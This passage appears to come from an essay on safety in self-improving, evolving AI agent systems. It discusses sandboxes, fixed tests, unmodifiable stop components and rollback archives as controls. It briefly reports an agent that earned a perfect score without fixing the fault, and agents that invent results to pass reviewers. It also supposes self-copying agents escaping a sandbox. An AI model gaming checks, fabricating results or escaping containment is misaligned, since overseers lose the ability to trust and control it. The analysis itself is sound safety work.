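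They reply that people can keep partial control by letting some parts evolve and keeping others fixed. In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues didn't let the agents change the tests or how parents were chosen, and they give safety as one of the reasons. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its judges evolve but promotes them based only on data that the agents can't alter. Researchers can also use the archive to trace a bad change to the version where it began and go back to an earlier one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest adding a part that no agent can modify and that can stop all the others.

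Many of these safeguards are constraints rather than objectives. A sealed-off computer, called a sandbox, limits what an agent can affect without ranking the agents inside it. Yan and colleagues similarly let agents change only certain files. A safety test could work as a minimal criterion that every agent must pass before it can have offspring. So people can give up a fixed objective for the sake of novelty and still keep some other forms of control.

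Keeping the objective fixed doesn't guarantee safety either. The agent that earned a perfect score without fixing the fault couldn't change the rules. Fixed data also protect only the qualities they measure. For example, a reviewer that matches human decisions about papers may still fail to notice that a writer has invented its results, and writers that invent results would then leave more descendants.

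The reply's weak point is that a sandbox works only while the agents can't escape. A cancer normally dies with the body it kills, but a program that had copied itself elsewhere could outlive the system it left. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect their own safeguards to come under strain, and perhaps become unworkable, as self-improving systems grow more capable. Nothing new can arise in the parts of a system that people keep fixed, so competing developers will be tempted to keep fewer parts fixed.
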